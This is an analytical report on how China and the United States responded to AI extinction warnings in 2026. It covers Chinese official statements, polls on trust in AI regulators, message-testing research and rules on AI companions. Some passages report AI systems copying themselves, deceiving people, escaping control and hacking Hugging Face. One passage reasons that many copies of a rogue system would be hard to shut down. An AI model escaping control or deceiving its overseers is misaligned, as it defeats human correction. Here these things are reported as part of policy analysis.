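The tone changed after 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower development of the most powerful models. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the idea. But Amodei attached conditions concerning China. According to the South Korean article *'AI 위협론', 미국과 중국의 입장은 어떻게 다른가* in OhmyNews, he thought the United States could slow down only as much as its lead over China allowed. He therefore wanted to ban exporting advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and to stop Chinese companies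 from training their models on the outputs of American ones without permission. Altman and Musk had publicly backed the slowdown but not these measures.

On 14 September a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry about the warnings over AI. Foreign press reports said the ministry had dismissed them as "fearmongering". The Russian newspaper Vedomosti, relying on Bloomberg, used a similar phrase. Mint reports that a spokesman applied the word "fearmongering" to American calls for a slowdown.

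The Chinese wording is narrower. In the reply printed by Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet, the spokesman Guo Jiakun criticised people who spread 威胁叙事, literally "threat narratives", and who engage in confrontation and malicious competition. He said this would only disrupt the global governance of AI and was in nobody's interest. Yicai says the question was about American AI companies that call China's AI development a threat to the United States. Xinhua says it started with the calls by Amodei, Altman and Musk for a slowdown. According to OhmyNews, the Reuters reporter raised both.

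"Threat narratives" could therefore mean stories about AI threatening humanity, stories about China threatening America, or both. The second reading fits the rest of the sentence better, because confrontation and malicious competition happen between countries. It also fits that week's news, since on 8 September three American security agencies had accused six Chinese companies of copying the abilities of American models on an industrial scale. So Guo's reply is poor evidence that Beijing thinks AI could not escape control.

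The next day, a Bloomberg journalist asked him how China viewed the slowdown and assessed the risk of people using AI to make biological weapons, as Guancha's *事关AI风险，中方再回应：注意到美国业界人士的言论* (2026) reports. The ministry responded that individual countries or companies could hardly find an effective solution alone and that all countries should make the rules together, according to *中国回应AI“放缓论”倡多边主义 学者指中美AI合作需剥离战略竞争* in Singapore's Lianhe Zaobao. The ministry was objecting to individual countries or companies setting limits on the pace of AI development, and left open whether there should be any.

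The state-run Global Times was blunter, calling Amodei's essay a Cold War playbook against China, according to Exame's *Chefe de espionagem da China alerta que IA pode ameaçar segurança política* (2026). Mint attributes the same charge to the ministry's spokesman, but it does not appear in the reply Yicai printed. Two days later, Global Times said Amodei was serving Anthropic's commercial interests by protecting its monopoly.

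Donald Trump dismissed the extinction warnings more sweepingly than anyone else that week. Lianhe Zaobao's *中国外交部：散播AI威胁叙事不符合任何一方利益* reports that he said the things the critics described were not going to happen and that the United States had to beat China. Most Americans in a Politico poll that week saw at least a moderate risk, so Trump's remarks don't represent American attitudes to extinction risk, and Guo's reply may not represent Chinese ones either.

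Two academics who spoke to Lianhe Zaobao made a distinction similar to the ministry's. Zhu Feida, of Singapore Management University, said that China takes the risks of AI models seriously but objects when others present its progress as the threat. Sun Chenghao, of Tsinghua University, accepted that Amodei's proposals could have legitimate security reasons, but thought they would become a policy of competition if they were judged by whether they slowed China down.

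### What the security minister put first

On 13 September, the day before Guo's first reply, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on AI in *China Cyberspace*, the cyberspace regulator's magazine. Bloomberg's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) calls it one of the clearest accounts yet of how China assesses the dangers. This table lists his six risks in the order given in the Chinese summary by JRJ, a financial news site.

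| Risk | Chen's examples |
|---|---|
| Political security | Hostile forces use deepfakes and automated accounts to spread political rumours and stir up conflict |
| Cyber attacks | Models such as Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber make it cheap to find and exploit software flaws |
| Stolen and leaked secrets | Foreign spies gather data with AI, and Chinese users put sensitive data into foreign products |
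| Unequal technological development | Some countries restrict exports, monopolise standards and keep their models closed |
| Social governance | Algorithms are opaque, data may be poisoned, and it is unclear who answers for automated decisions |
| Warfare | AI took a key role in the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran |

Chen's top concern is headed 政治安全 (political security), which he explained as the security of China's political system, institutions and ideology. Catherine Thorbecke, a Bloomberg columnist, describes this concern as social stability, but Chen ranks social order in the wider sense fifth. A rumour that threatened the party's hold on power would still come under his first concern, even if it caused no disorder in the streets.

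Thorbecke's *AI Armageddon looks different from China* points out that he did not mention human extinction. In most of his six risks, people or governments use AI against China. The closest he came to describing a machine that escapes control was a warning that open-source AI agents, popularly called "lobsters", could let human intruders take over a user's device.

The minister's essay, published in an official magazine the day after Amodei's, was probably not Beijing's answer to it. Bloomberg found no mention of the American calls in the essay and no sign that anyone had coordinated the timing. Such an article also probably took longer than a day to prepare.

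Chen's job also explains much of his list. He runs China's main civilian intelligence agency, and few security ministers in any country would rank runaway superintelligence above foreign spies. The regulator whose magazine had printed his essay described rather different dangers in the 2026 edition of its framework, published on 14 September, within two days of the essay. According to Mint, the framework said that AI was increasingly able to act on people's behalf, interact with the physical world and deceive.

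Henry Gao, a law professor at Singapore Management University, took the essay as a signal for talks with the United States later that month. He argues in *中國國安部長警告：AI恐成為外國勢力 威脅共產黨統治*, a report in the Chinese-language newspaper World Journal, that Beijing sees AI safety as a contest with adversaries rather than a shared humanitarian mission, and would not trade political security for an international agreement. His view fits Chen's essay well but Xi's speech only in part, since Xi asked for international consensus and attacked American policy in the same few minutes.

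Some of the measures Chen proposes would be useful whatever the danger. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) lists a supervision platform to monitor risks and give early warnings, stronger security reviews, and laws on AI research and development. Officials who built such a platform to catch foreign propaganda could also use it to look for AI systems that copy themselves, if they were instructed to. But Chen also wanted faster progress on chips and software. In Cowhig's translation of the essay's opening, *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, he describes innovation as the primary driving force and security as the baseline requirement.

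### "Pull the plug"

Two weeks later Lily Kuo of The New York Times described Chinese reactions to the American warnings. Many people saw the warnings as typically Western or as a trick to keep Chinese companies from overtaking their rivals. Others were confident that the state could deal with a rogue system. According to *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), The Straits Times' reprint of the article, they thought it could pull the plug, impose an internet blackout and "haul in those responsible".

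The suspicion has some basis. A leading company can gain from a slowdown if everyone has to stop at their current level. Amodei openly wanted to widen the American lead, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. People in Chinese technology circles call this "fear marketing", according to Minval, an Azerbaijani news site that summarised Kuo's article.

A profit motive does not make a warning false, though. It also cannot explain the warnings from Chinese scientists who had raised similar dangers earlier and had no American market share to protect, or from Coxon, who gave up a job at Anthropic.

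Minval quotes a woman who points out that Chinese authorities can cut the electricity to a whole city or take away people's phones. She asks how anyone could persuade the party that something in a computer threatens it. This confidence in state power is reasonable for some incidents. If an AI agent in a Chinese data centre started attacking other companies, a government that can order a shutdown within minutes might limit the damage better than one that has to go to court first.

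The argument for pulling the plug assumes that officials notice in time, know everywhere the system is running, and control all of those places. Suppose they have a 99% chance of finding and shutting down any one copy, and each attempt is independent. If there are 100 copies, their chance of shutting down all of them is about 37% (0.99^100). Official Chinese documents already contain two of the strongest objections to the argument. The regulator's 2025 description included AI that copies itself, and its 2026 edition mentions deception, which would make copies harder to find.

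Another problem is that Chinese companies publish many of their models for anyone to download, and cutting off electricity in China would not stop a copy running on a server in Texas or Warsaw. According to OhmyNews, Chinese models in the first week of September processed about 57 trillion of the 115 trillion tokens, or pieces of text, that passed through OpenRouter, an international service offering many models. Beijing also has no way to shut down a runaway American system. An internet blackout might keep one out of China for a time, but it would be disruptive, since more than 500 million people use AI products, by Chen's count.

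Some Chinese engineers told Mint that an existential threat felt distant because their own models trailed American ones by months or more. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, suggested that people in American laboratories may see more dangerous behaviour because their systems are more advanced. Jie Cai, who studies AI safety at Tsinghua, told The New York Times that people in China still think AI is at a very early stage and pay most attention to capabilities. Others in Kuo's article gave cultural reasons, such as a view of technology as a companion rather than a destroyer.

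If Qian is right, this calm reflects the state of Chinese models in 2026 and should fade as they catch up, so it is not evidence of a lasting national attitude. Being a few months behind is also little reason for calm if the danger comes from the most advanced system anywhere.

In June 2026, three months before Kuo's article, the American magazine WIRED reported on Chinese experts who were worried. The two reports are compatible, because journalists will hear different things from safety researchers than from engineers and people in the wider industry. Neither report measures how common each view is.

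Other public statements support WIRED's account of at least some of the country's most senior scientists. MIRI quotes Andrew Yao, who in June 2025 called for attention to "existential risks" and warned that sufficiently intelligent models will deceive people. He helps to lead CnAISDA, China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes, with Zeng Yi and Xue Lan, who have voiced similar concerns. Kuo's article is better evidence of the mood in the industry than of expert opinion, and it does not show that Chinese experts as a group regard extinction as a Western fantasy.

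### The Qiushi essay

In November 2026 Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published the essay "What practical challenges does global AI governance face?" According to the essay, frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

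The essay went further than Xi did in July, when he spoke of losing control without saying what might follow. It also named the mechanism that, according to the professor Field and colleagues interviewed, people on Weibo had thought impossible a year earlier. Chinese officials and academics can now raise the subject more safely because they can cite a party journal. For the same reason, their warnings will reveal less about what they privately believe.

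An essay in Qiushi has no legal force and does not commit the government to slowing anything down. The contrast with Chen's list also does not prove that Beijing changed its mind between September and November, because different people wrote the two texts for different purposes. Beijing wants countries to negotiate global rules through the United Nations rather than receive them from American companies, and a danger to all of humanity is a good argument for such rules. The authors may believe in the danger and also find it useful for making that case.

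Chinese companies are working towards systems that could set off such an explosion. Tang Jie, a co-founder of the AI company Z.AI, told employees in July that the company would spend the next two years working on AI that can improve itself, Mint reports. He also promised "extreme safety governance", including billions of dollars for research into how AI systems reach their decisions.

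## Whom people trust to control AI

Some Chinese people were calm about rogue AI in September 2026 because they expected the state to deal with it. This suggests that attitudes in China and the United States differ because people who trust their government to control AI have less reason to worry about it. Comparisons between countries give this idea some support, but evidence about individuals is harder to interpret, and the largest surveys on the subject left out China.

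### Trust in Europe and North America in 2025

In early 2025, Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries how much they trusted China, the United States, the European Union (EU) and their own country to regulate AI effectively. Poushter, Fagan and Corichi (2025) report in *How People Around the World View AI* that a median of 53% had a lot of trust or some trust in the EU, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China. These medians give each country equal weight, regardless of population.

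Pew surveyed national samples, mostly by telephone or face to face, rather than relying on online volunteers. The table shows the percentage of people who trusted each regulator and the percentage who felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life.

| Country | Own country | EU | United States | China | More concerned than excited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 44 | 43 | 44 | 13 | 50 |
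| Canada | 64 | 57 | 33 | 17 | 45 |
| Britain | 57 | 56 | 37 | 24 | 39 |
| France | 47 | 47 | 21 | 17 | 35 |
| Germany | 70 | 71 | 33 | 23 | 29 |
| Greece | 22 | 38 | 37 | 34 | 47 |
| Hungary | 56 | 56 | 56 | 43 | 33 |
| Italy | 37 | 42 | 32 | 33 | 50 |
| Netherlands | 68 | 68 | 35 | 25 | 34 |
| Poland | 53 | 44 | 37 | 13 | 37 |
| Spain | 55 | 61 | 34 | 31 | 39 |
| Sweden | 55 | 54 | 25 | 15 | 31 |

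Americans trusted the EU to control AI about as much as they trusted their own country, while Canadians trusted the EU far more than they trusted the United States. About seven in ten Germans and Dutch people trusted the EU, but only about four in ten Greeks and Italians did. Greeks still trusted the EU more than their own country, by 16 points, while Poles trusted their own country more, by nine points.

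These answers reflect people's opinions of governments in general as well as of AI policy. Among Poles with a favourable view of the EU, 61% trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 17% of those with an unfavourable view. In Germany, 43% of people who liked the right-wing populist party Alternative for Germany trusted the EU on AI, compared with 78% of those who did not. Few of these people are likely to have read the EU's AI law, so the 53% is poor evidence of informed global approval of European regulation.

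Americans' trust in their own country to regulate AI also differs by party. In March 2025, two months after Donald Trump returned to office, 54% of Republicans and Republican-leaning people trusted the United States to do so, compared with 36% of Democrats and Democratic-leaning people. In most of the 25 countries surveyed, supporters of the governing parties were more trusting than other people. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) found in February 2026 that Democrats had become less confident than Republicans in the government's ability to regulate AI.

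### Where people trust China more than the United States

In 2025, no public surveyed in Europe, the United States or Canada clearly trusted China more than the United States to regulate AI. Italians came closest, with 33% trusting China and 32% trusting the United States, a difference well within sampling error. Indonesians, South Africans, Turks and Mexicans trusted China more. The gap was largest in Mexico, where 38% trusted China and 24% trusted the United States.

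Between February and June 2026, Pew again asked about trust in foreign regulators, in 12 of the 37 countries it surveyed. Pew Research Center's *Do people trust China, the U.S. or the EU to regulate AI?* (2026) reports that a median of 43% trust China to regulate AI, 35% trust the United States and 34% trust the EU. Pew had previously found that the EU was the most trusted of the three and China the least.

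None of the 12 places was among the 25 countries surveyed in 2025, so this is not a trend. They are mostly middle-income, and none is in Europe or North America. Of China, the EU and the United States, China was the most trusted in Bangladesh, Malaysia, Pakistan, Sri Lanka, and the West Bank and East Jerusalem. Singaporeans trusted China and the EU most. The Philippines was the only place where the United States was the most trusted. If Pew had asked Germans and Canadians again, the EU might well have come first again.

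Opinion could also have shifted in the countries surveyed in 2025. Pew Research Center's *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S* (2026) describes a wider change in China's favour, and trust in a regulator tends to follow opinions of the country. But the two sets of countries don't overlap, so comparing them can't show how much trust changed, if at all.

Pew Research Center repeated its question about concern and excitement in *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (2026). The share who were more concerned than excited about AI rose by nine points in Sweden, eight in Poland, seven in the Netherlands and six in Hungary, while American views were fairly stable. Concern rose in the Netherlands even though the Dutch had been among the most trusting publics in 2025. Their trust may have fallen too, but Pew did not ask about trust again.

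The Polish result is compatible with the Ipsos surveys, in which Polish nervousness fell slightly over the same year, because the questions differ. Ipsos asks about nervousness and excitement separately, whereas Pew asks people to weigh concern against excitement. Ipsos found that Polish excitement fell by five points, and someone who becomes less excited can become "more concerned than excited" without becoming more nervous.

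### How few Americans trust their government with AI

Ipsos also asked people in 2025 whether they trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly. Only 31% of Americans did, the lowest share among the 30 countries for which Stanford HAI gives results. The average was 54%, and the highest was 81%, in Singapore. The share was 40% in Canada, 39% in Britain, 42% in France, 49% in Germany and 61% in Poland.

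Pew's figure for Americans, 44%, is 13 points higher than Ipsos's, although both interviewed Americans within the same two weeks. In Pew's survey, people in five countries trusted their own country less than Americans did: Greece (which Ipsos did not survey), Argentina, Brazil, Italy and Japan. The claim that Americans' trust is the lowest in the world therefore holds only for the countries Ipsos surveyed and the question it asked.

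Pew asked about trust in the country, and Ipsos about trust in the government. An American who distrusts the current administration may still have some faith in the courts or state legislatures. Pew also counted people with only "some" trust, which is an easy standard to meet. Both differences would tend to raise Pew's figures everywhere, so they don't fully explain why those figures are higher in Germany (by 21 points) and Canada (by 24) but lower in Poland (by eight) and Italy (by 13). Differences between telephone and online samples may account for some of this variation.

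These surveys have no comparable figure for China. Pew did not interview anyone there in 2025, and China is not in the list of places in Pew Research Center's *Concerns about AI are especially widespread in high-income countries* (2026). Stanford HAI's chart of the Ipsos results on trust in government also omits China.

People who attribute Chinese calm about AI to trust tend to cite trust in government generally. Edelman, a public relations company that runs a yearly online survey of trust in institutions, has put it at 86% in China and 39% in the United States. Respondents in China may not have answered candidly, and even someone who did could trust the government to run the railways but have no opinion about its ability to control AI. Party politics may also widen the gap, because American averages include supporters of the party that lost the last election, and China has no such group.

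### The correlation between countries

In Pew's 2025 data, the share of people who are more concerned than excited about AI tends to be lower in countries where more people trust their own country to regulate it. The correlation across all 25 countries is about −0.51, on a scale where −1 means that concern falls in a perfectly straight line as trust rises and 0 means no linear relationship. Differences in trust therefore account statistically for about a quarter of the variation in concern between countries (−0.51 squared is 0.26).

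India and Greece account for much of this correlation. India has the highest trust (89%) and nearly the lowest concern (19%), while Greece has the lowest trust (22%) and high concern (47%). Without them, the correlation weakens to −0.35, which could easily arise by chance among 23 countries. India's concern figure is low partly because about a quarter of Indian respondents did not say how they felt about AI.

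Several countries do not fit the pattern at all:

| Country | Trust own country to regulate AI (%) | More concerned than excited (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | 65 | 49 |
| Canada | 64 | 45 |
| South Korea | 55 | 16 |
| Nigeria | 46 | 24 |
| Japan | 41 | 28 |

Trust and concern are both high among Canadians and Australians and both low among the Japanese. South Koreans have the median level of trust and the lowest level of concern.

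Some of these exceptions depend on the pollster. In the Ipsos survey, only 40% of Canadians trusted their government to regulate AI and 64% were nervous about AI products, so Canada fits the theory. Japan does not fit it in either survey, and is a bigger exception in the Ipsos one. Almost the same share of Japanese (32%) and Americans (31%) trusted their government, but 29% of Japanese were nervous, against 64% of Americans. Similarly, within the EU, trust was 49% in both Ireland and Germany, but 64% of the Irish were nervous, against 46% of Germans.

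The French and the Swedes trusted the United States least of the publics in Pew's European and North American table, but they were much less concerned about AI than Americans were. This counts against one possible defense of the theory, which is that Europeans' concern should rise with distrust of Washington rather than of their own governments, since most leading AI models come from American or Chinese companies.

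### Why averages cannot settle it

Trust in government and worry about AI could be correlated across countries even if trust had no effect on anyone's worry. Suppose that in one country 80% of people trust the government, and 30% worry about AI, both among those who trust it and among those who do not. In a second country, 40% trust the government, and 50% of each group worry about AI.

In both countries, trusting people are no calmer than their neighbours, even though the more trusting country is calmer on average, as the theory predicts. Something else must cause the difference between the countries, such as wages that rose in the more trusting one and stagnated in the other. Statisticians call the mistake of inferring individual behaviour from group averages the ecological fallacy.

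*Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026) reports a Pew survey from June 2025 in which 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI. Three months earlier, Republicans had been 18 percentage points more likely than Democrats to trust the United States to regulate it. This suggests that trust does not strongly reduce worry, unless some other difference between the parties offset its effect.

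The history of the two parties fits the theory better. In earlier surveys, going back to 2021, Republicans were more worried than Democrats. That difference disappeared around the time a Republican president took office, and by early 2026 Republicans were also less sceptical of federal regulation than Democrats. Trust may have reduced their worry, but people may also feel better about the country's future in general, including AI, when their party is in power.

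### What individuals' answers show

Outside the United States, Poushter and colleagues asked the same people how they felt about AI and whether they trusted their own country to regulate it, so the two attitudes can be compared within individuals. In 19 countries, people who were more excited than concerned about AI were more likely to trust their country to regulate it than people who were more concerned than excited. The gap was 35 percentage points in Greece, 29 in Poland, 28 in France, 22 in Germany, 20 in Britain and 19 in Canada. Pew could not make this comparison for Americans because it asked the two questions of different samples.

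These figures give the share of worried people who trust, but the theory is about the share of trusting people who worry. That share can be calculated from the published percentages. Pew's results imply that out of 100 Germans, 29 are mainly concerned about AI, and about 16 of those (56%) trust Germany to regulate it. Another 53 are equally concerned and excited, of whom 40 trust Germany, and 17 are mainly excited, of whom 13 do. In total, 69 trust Germany, and 16 of them (23%) are mainly concerned. Among the roughly 30 who distrust Germany on AI or are unsure, 13 (43%) are mainly concerned.

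Germans who trust their country to regulate AI are thus less likely than other Germans to be mainly concerned about it, by about 20 points. In Canada, the same calculation shows that 43% of those who trust their country are mainly concerned, compared with about 50% of the rest. A Canadian who trusts Canada to regulate AI is therefore about as likely to be mainly concerned as a German who does not trust Germany. Lack of trust in their own country cannot be most of the reason Canadians are more worried than Germans.

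By a rough estimate, trust would explain less than half of the gap in nervousness about AI between China and the United States, even on generous assumptions. Among the European countries in the survey and Canada, the difference in concern between trusting people and others is largest in Italy, at about 23 points. If trust causes all of that difference and would have the same effect in China and the United States, the 47-point gap in trust between the two countries in Edelman's figures would make the Chinese less worried by 0.47 × 23, or about 11 points. The gap in nervousness in the 2026 Ipsos survey was 24 points. With the smaller Canadian difference, trust would explain about four points of it.

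This estimate combines three surveys that measured different things, so its exact figures are unreliable. It also leaves out any effect of good government on people who distrust the government. If a state does stop AI fraud, its critics will lose less money to fraud too. In that case, competent regulation would be lowering the worry, with trust as a by-product.

Causation may also run the other way, with beliefs about AI's dangers affecting trust in governments to control it. People who think AI is mostly harmless will probably find it easy to believe that a government can regulate it, because they see little that needs regulating, while those who expect AI to outsmart its developers may doubt that any government could control it, even if they respect its officials.

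A third factor, such as knowledge of AI, could explain both people's trust in regulators and their level of concern about AI. In 2026, 26% of Germans who had heard a lot about AI were mainly concerned about it, compared with 41% of those who had heard little or nothing. In the 12 countries where Pew asked, people who knew more about AI also tended to trust foreign regulators more. Education, support for the governing party or general optimism might have similar effects, and Pew's published comparisons do not control for these.

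People who like AI probably tend to think well of everyone involved with it, including distant governments. In Mexico, 56% of those who were mainly excited about AI trusted China to regulate it, compared with 32% of those who were mainly concerned. In Brazil, 58% of the mainly excited trusted the United States to regulate it, compared with 30% of the mainly concerned. Faith in Chinese regulators is unlikely to be the reason many Mexicans feel calm about AI, though it can't be ruled out, since Mexicans may use Chinese models and benefit if Beijing regulates them well.

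An experiment could separate these explanations better than another international poll. Researchers could tell a random half of their respondents about a new, well-run safety agency, check that this raised trust, and compare how worried the two halves were.

### Companies and scientists

In the 2025 Ipsos survey *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands*, an average of 54% across 30 countries trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, and 48% trusted that companies using AI would keep their data safe. The six-point difference does not show that people trust governments more than companies overall, because the two questions concern different tasks. Many people might trust a bank to protect their data but not to decide how dangerous its own software is.

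Americans lean towards distrust. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) reports on Pew's survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026, in which 67% distrusted the government to regulate AI and 59% distrusted companies to develop and use it responsibly. At least 26% must therefore have distrusted both, and moving responsibility from companies to a federal agency would do little to reassure them.

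The 67% is not directly comparable with Pew's finding from March 2025 that 47% of Americans distrusted the United States to regulate AI, because the newer question named the government and asked about confidence. Most of the 20-point rise in a year could come from the change in wording.

The Pew and Ipsos questions discussed here did not cover trust in scientists, which might even increase worry. Scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Zeng Yi have been among the most prominent people warning about extinction, and someone who trusts them has more reason to be afraid than someone who thinks they are exaggerating. A person in China who trusts both the party and Zeng might expect the state to manage ordinary dangers and still fear superintelligence. General questions about trust in "institutions" would not separate these two kinds of trust.

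### Wanting rules without trusting the regulator

People can distrust the government and still want it to regulate AI. In 2025, the Civic Health and Institutions Project, which surveys all 50 American states, asked whether federal regulation of AI would go too far or not far enough. Stanford HAI reports that 41% said not far enough, 27% said too far, and the rest were unsure. In every state, more people worried about too little regulation than too much. Among people aged 65 and over, 51% worried about too little.

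These answers fit with distrust of the government, because people who say regulation "will not go far enough" expect the government to fall short. An American may want strict rules because companies seem reckless, but doubt that the government will write or enforce them.

In other places, people may both want rules and trust the government to make them. India had the highest trust in Pew's 2025 survey, and in a survey by Ipsos and Google, 54% of Indians prioritized protecting industries from AI through regulation over pursuing advances in science and medicine, compared with 41% across all the countries surveyed. The students in Beijing, 85% of whom supported government regulation of AI, may also trust their government to regulate it, but Corvino and Li's published results on regulation cover only whether the government should act, not whether it would act well.

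In 2025, 13% of Americans trusted China to regulate AI effectively, and 76% did not. Americans who want the United States and China to restrain their most powerful AI systems would therefore probably want a way to check that China had done so.

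## Which harms come first: children, dignity, jobs and privacy

Americans who want stricter rules for AI may have different harms in mind, such as teenagers' attachment to chatbots, job losses or human extinction. Campaigners want to know which of these concerns gets people to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 short messages on 1,063 people in the United States on 20 and 21 October 2025. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst.

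### Testing which messages move people

The messages covered six themes, with three on each. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four messages chosen at random and picked the most and least compelling as reasons to take action, such as signing a petition or contacting their local representative. Respondents belonged to online panels, and the team weighted their answers by gender, age, region, education and vote in the 2024 presidential election.

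Each message appeared about 3,500 times (1,063 × 15 × 4 ÷ 18). A message scores around zero if people pick it as most and least compelling equally often. Messages about jobs had the highest average score, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had a modest effect. Respondents tended to pick messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least compelling, and existential risk scored lowest. According to the paper's summary, existential risk did worst in every demographic group, but in the detailed results it came last or second-last in most groups and fourth of six themes among people aged 18 to 24.

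The scores are relative, because every question made respondents pick the least compelling of four messages, even if they would have signed a petition about any of the 18. So the test shows that Americans find warnings about extinction less compelling than warnings about jobs, but it can't show that the extinction warnings are ineffective.

It also does not show that Americans think extinction is unlikely. In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024), US voters rated existential risks as more likely than AI experts did. The jobs messages, though successful, may also not lead to much action. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected their own jobs with politics, and often thought retraining was their own responsibility.

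Each theme had only three messages, so one badly chosen message can lower a whole theme's score. In the mental health theme, a message about an AI therapist that made its user doubt reality pulled the score down, while the other two messages averaged zero. Extinction might also have scored higher with a better message.

Focus groups suggest that a real incident could make Americans take catastrophic AI risks more seriously. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of sessions with American conservatives and liberals in July and August 2026. The first script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing and conservatives did not. The second described how OpenAI's agents had escaped and hacked Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of the incident, many were horrified,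 and catastrophic risks no longer seemed like fearmongering to them. Engagious had also changed other parts of the script, such as by admitting that the subject sounds like science fiction, so the incident may not fully explain the different response. In the first round, participants had supported the proposed regulations whether or not they feared a catastrophe.

Trippenbach and colleagues suspect that much of the population may be "constitutionally incapable" of engaging with warnings about extinction, because people avoid reminders of death. They concede having no direct experimental evidence of this for AI. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) provides a counterexample. After a talk and a two-sided conversation at Harvard, the audience's median estimate of existential risk from advanced AI "developed unimpeded" rose from 50% to 70%, and people who had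 known least about the subject changed their estimates most. But people who go to such a talk are hardly typical, and few members of the public would start at 50%.

### Children: what people fear and what states have done

In the message test, the three messages about children did well among parents and non-parents alike and had the most consistent scores. In June 2025 Trippenbach's organisation, the Seismic Foundation, had also surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Among parents, 69% worried about their children having a romantic relationship with an AI, and 52% about a friendship with one. In the whole sample, slightly more people were concerned about AI disrupting relationships (60%) than about its effect on jobs (57%). These figures combine all five countries, so they can't show whether Europeans and Americans differ.

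China has gone further than most countries in regulating such relationships. The Cyberspace Administration published draft rules for human-like AI on 27 December 2025 and took comments until 25 January 2026 (*China proposes new rules to govern human-like AI*, by the law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners, 2026). It adopted the final version with four other government bodies on 10 April, according to Digital Policy Alert, and the rules took effect on 15 July.

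China's rules on AI companion bots apply to services that offer "sustained emotional interaction", but not to customer service, office tools, education or research. According to Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026), providers must remind users of any age after two hours of continuous use, interrupt with a pop-up when they show signs of dependency, and intervene in cases of extreme distress.

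China's new rules on AI companions are stricter for minors. According to Global Times' *New regulations reshaping how people interact with AI companions* (2026), providers may not offer minors virtual romantic partners or family members. They may offer other human-like services, but need a guardian's consent for children under 14. *China bans AI companion services for minors under new rules* (Zhang, 2026) describes a broader ban than the rules impose.

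The fines are small. *Yapay zekada yeni tehlike*, a report in the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ, puts them at 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $15,000), rising to 200,000 yuan for serious harm to a user's life or health. Regulators can also stop a service from registering new users or shut it down, which a large company would probably fear more. Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao, three of China's main AI platforms, suspended the features that let users create their own characters.

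Adults lost those features too. Global Times interviewed a 20-year-old student in Wuhan who had talked to an AI companion almost every day and now sees reminders of how long she has been chatting. A 16-year-old in Henan, who had used Doubao when he had problems he couldn't discuss with anyone else, stopped using it. Other minors have got around the age checks.

Chinese public opinion on the subject is much harder to find than the rules. Xinhua cites a 2025 survey by the China Youth and Children Research Center of more than 8,500 minors, in which over 60% had used AI and more than 20% said they only wanted to chat with AI, not real people. The survey is evidence of a possible problem, but not of what Chinese adults want the state to do about it. Yeniçağ reports that many heavy users of the services objected to the rules.

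*Survey reveals job concerns in time of AI* (Zhou, 2026) reports that about 80% of Chinese parents with middling to high wealth were concerned about AI's effect on their children's future employment, though only about a quarter had taken any concrete action. Worry about children can therefore also be worry about jobs. These parents are richer than most, and the survey does not show whether they also worry about chatbots.

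The draft also had purposes beyond child protection. It barred companion services from producing content that endangers national security or involves illegal religious activities, obscenity, gambling or violence. These restrictions reflect the broad Chinese sense of *anquan*, and a parent who welcomes the ban on virtual boyfriends doesn't necessarily support the others.

The European Union has no equivalent law on AI companions. Its AI Act bans systems that distort people's behaviour by exploiting vulnerabilities due to their age, if this causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Breaking the ban can bring a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. This is far more than the penalty in China, but the offence is less specific. A European prosecutor would have to show manipulation and actual or likely harm, while a Chinese regulator only has to find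 that a platform offered a 15-year-old a virtual girlfriend.

In November 2025 the European Parliament passed a non-binding resolution calling for a minimum age of 16 for AI companions and social media, or 13 with parental consent. Britain has announced a minimum age of 18 for chatbots that offer sexualised or romantic companionship, according to Global Times. The Seismic Foundation's poll shows that parents are worried, but it doesn't show which of these official measures they would choose.

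In the United States, much of the pressure comes through the courts. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, following Florida in June, Tech Policy Press reported that month. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions and in some cases assisted or failed to discourage suicide. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for young users. A California law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires a reminder every three hours for users known to be minors and lets people harmed by violations sue the chatbot's operator.

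American school districts have acted on another worry, that pupils will let AI do their thinking. In September 2026 New York City banned generative AI for pupils in elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students, according to Education Week. China's education ministry issued milder guidelines in 2025, which bar primary-school pupils from using open-ended generative AI on their own.

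Lawsuits and school bans are weak evidence of what the American public wants, because a few officials can start them. But other evidence suggests that the public has similar concerns. Trippenbach and colleagues cite a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which two-thirds of Americans feared that people would replace human relationships with AI companions. Engagious found widespread concern about AI's effect on children's education and development, even among people who did not think AI was reducing their own intelligence.

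Trippenbach and colleagues hope that concern about children will lead to rules that also reduce catastrophic risks, such as safety tests before release, independent audits and liability for harm. They also warn that governments might stop at age restrictions. So far, the Chinese and British measures on AI companions are closer to age restrictions alone. An age check doesn't show whether a model would deceive its developers, but a court order to disclose a company's internal safety tests might.

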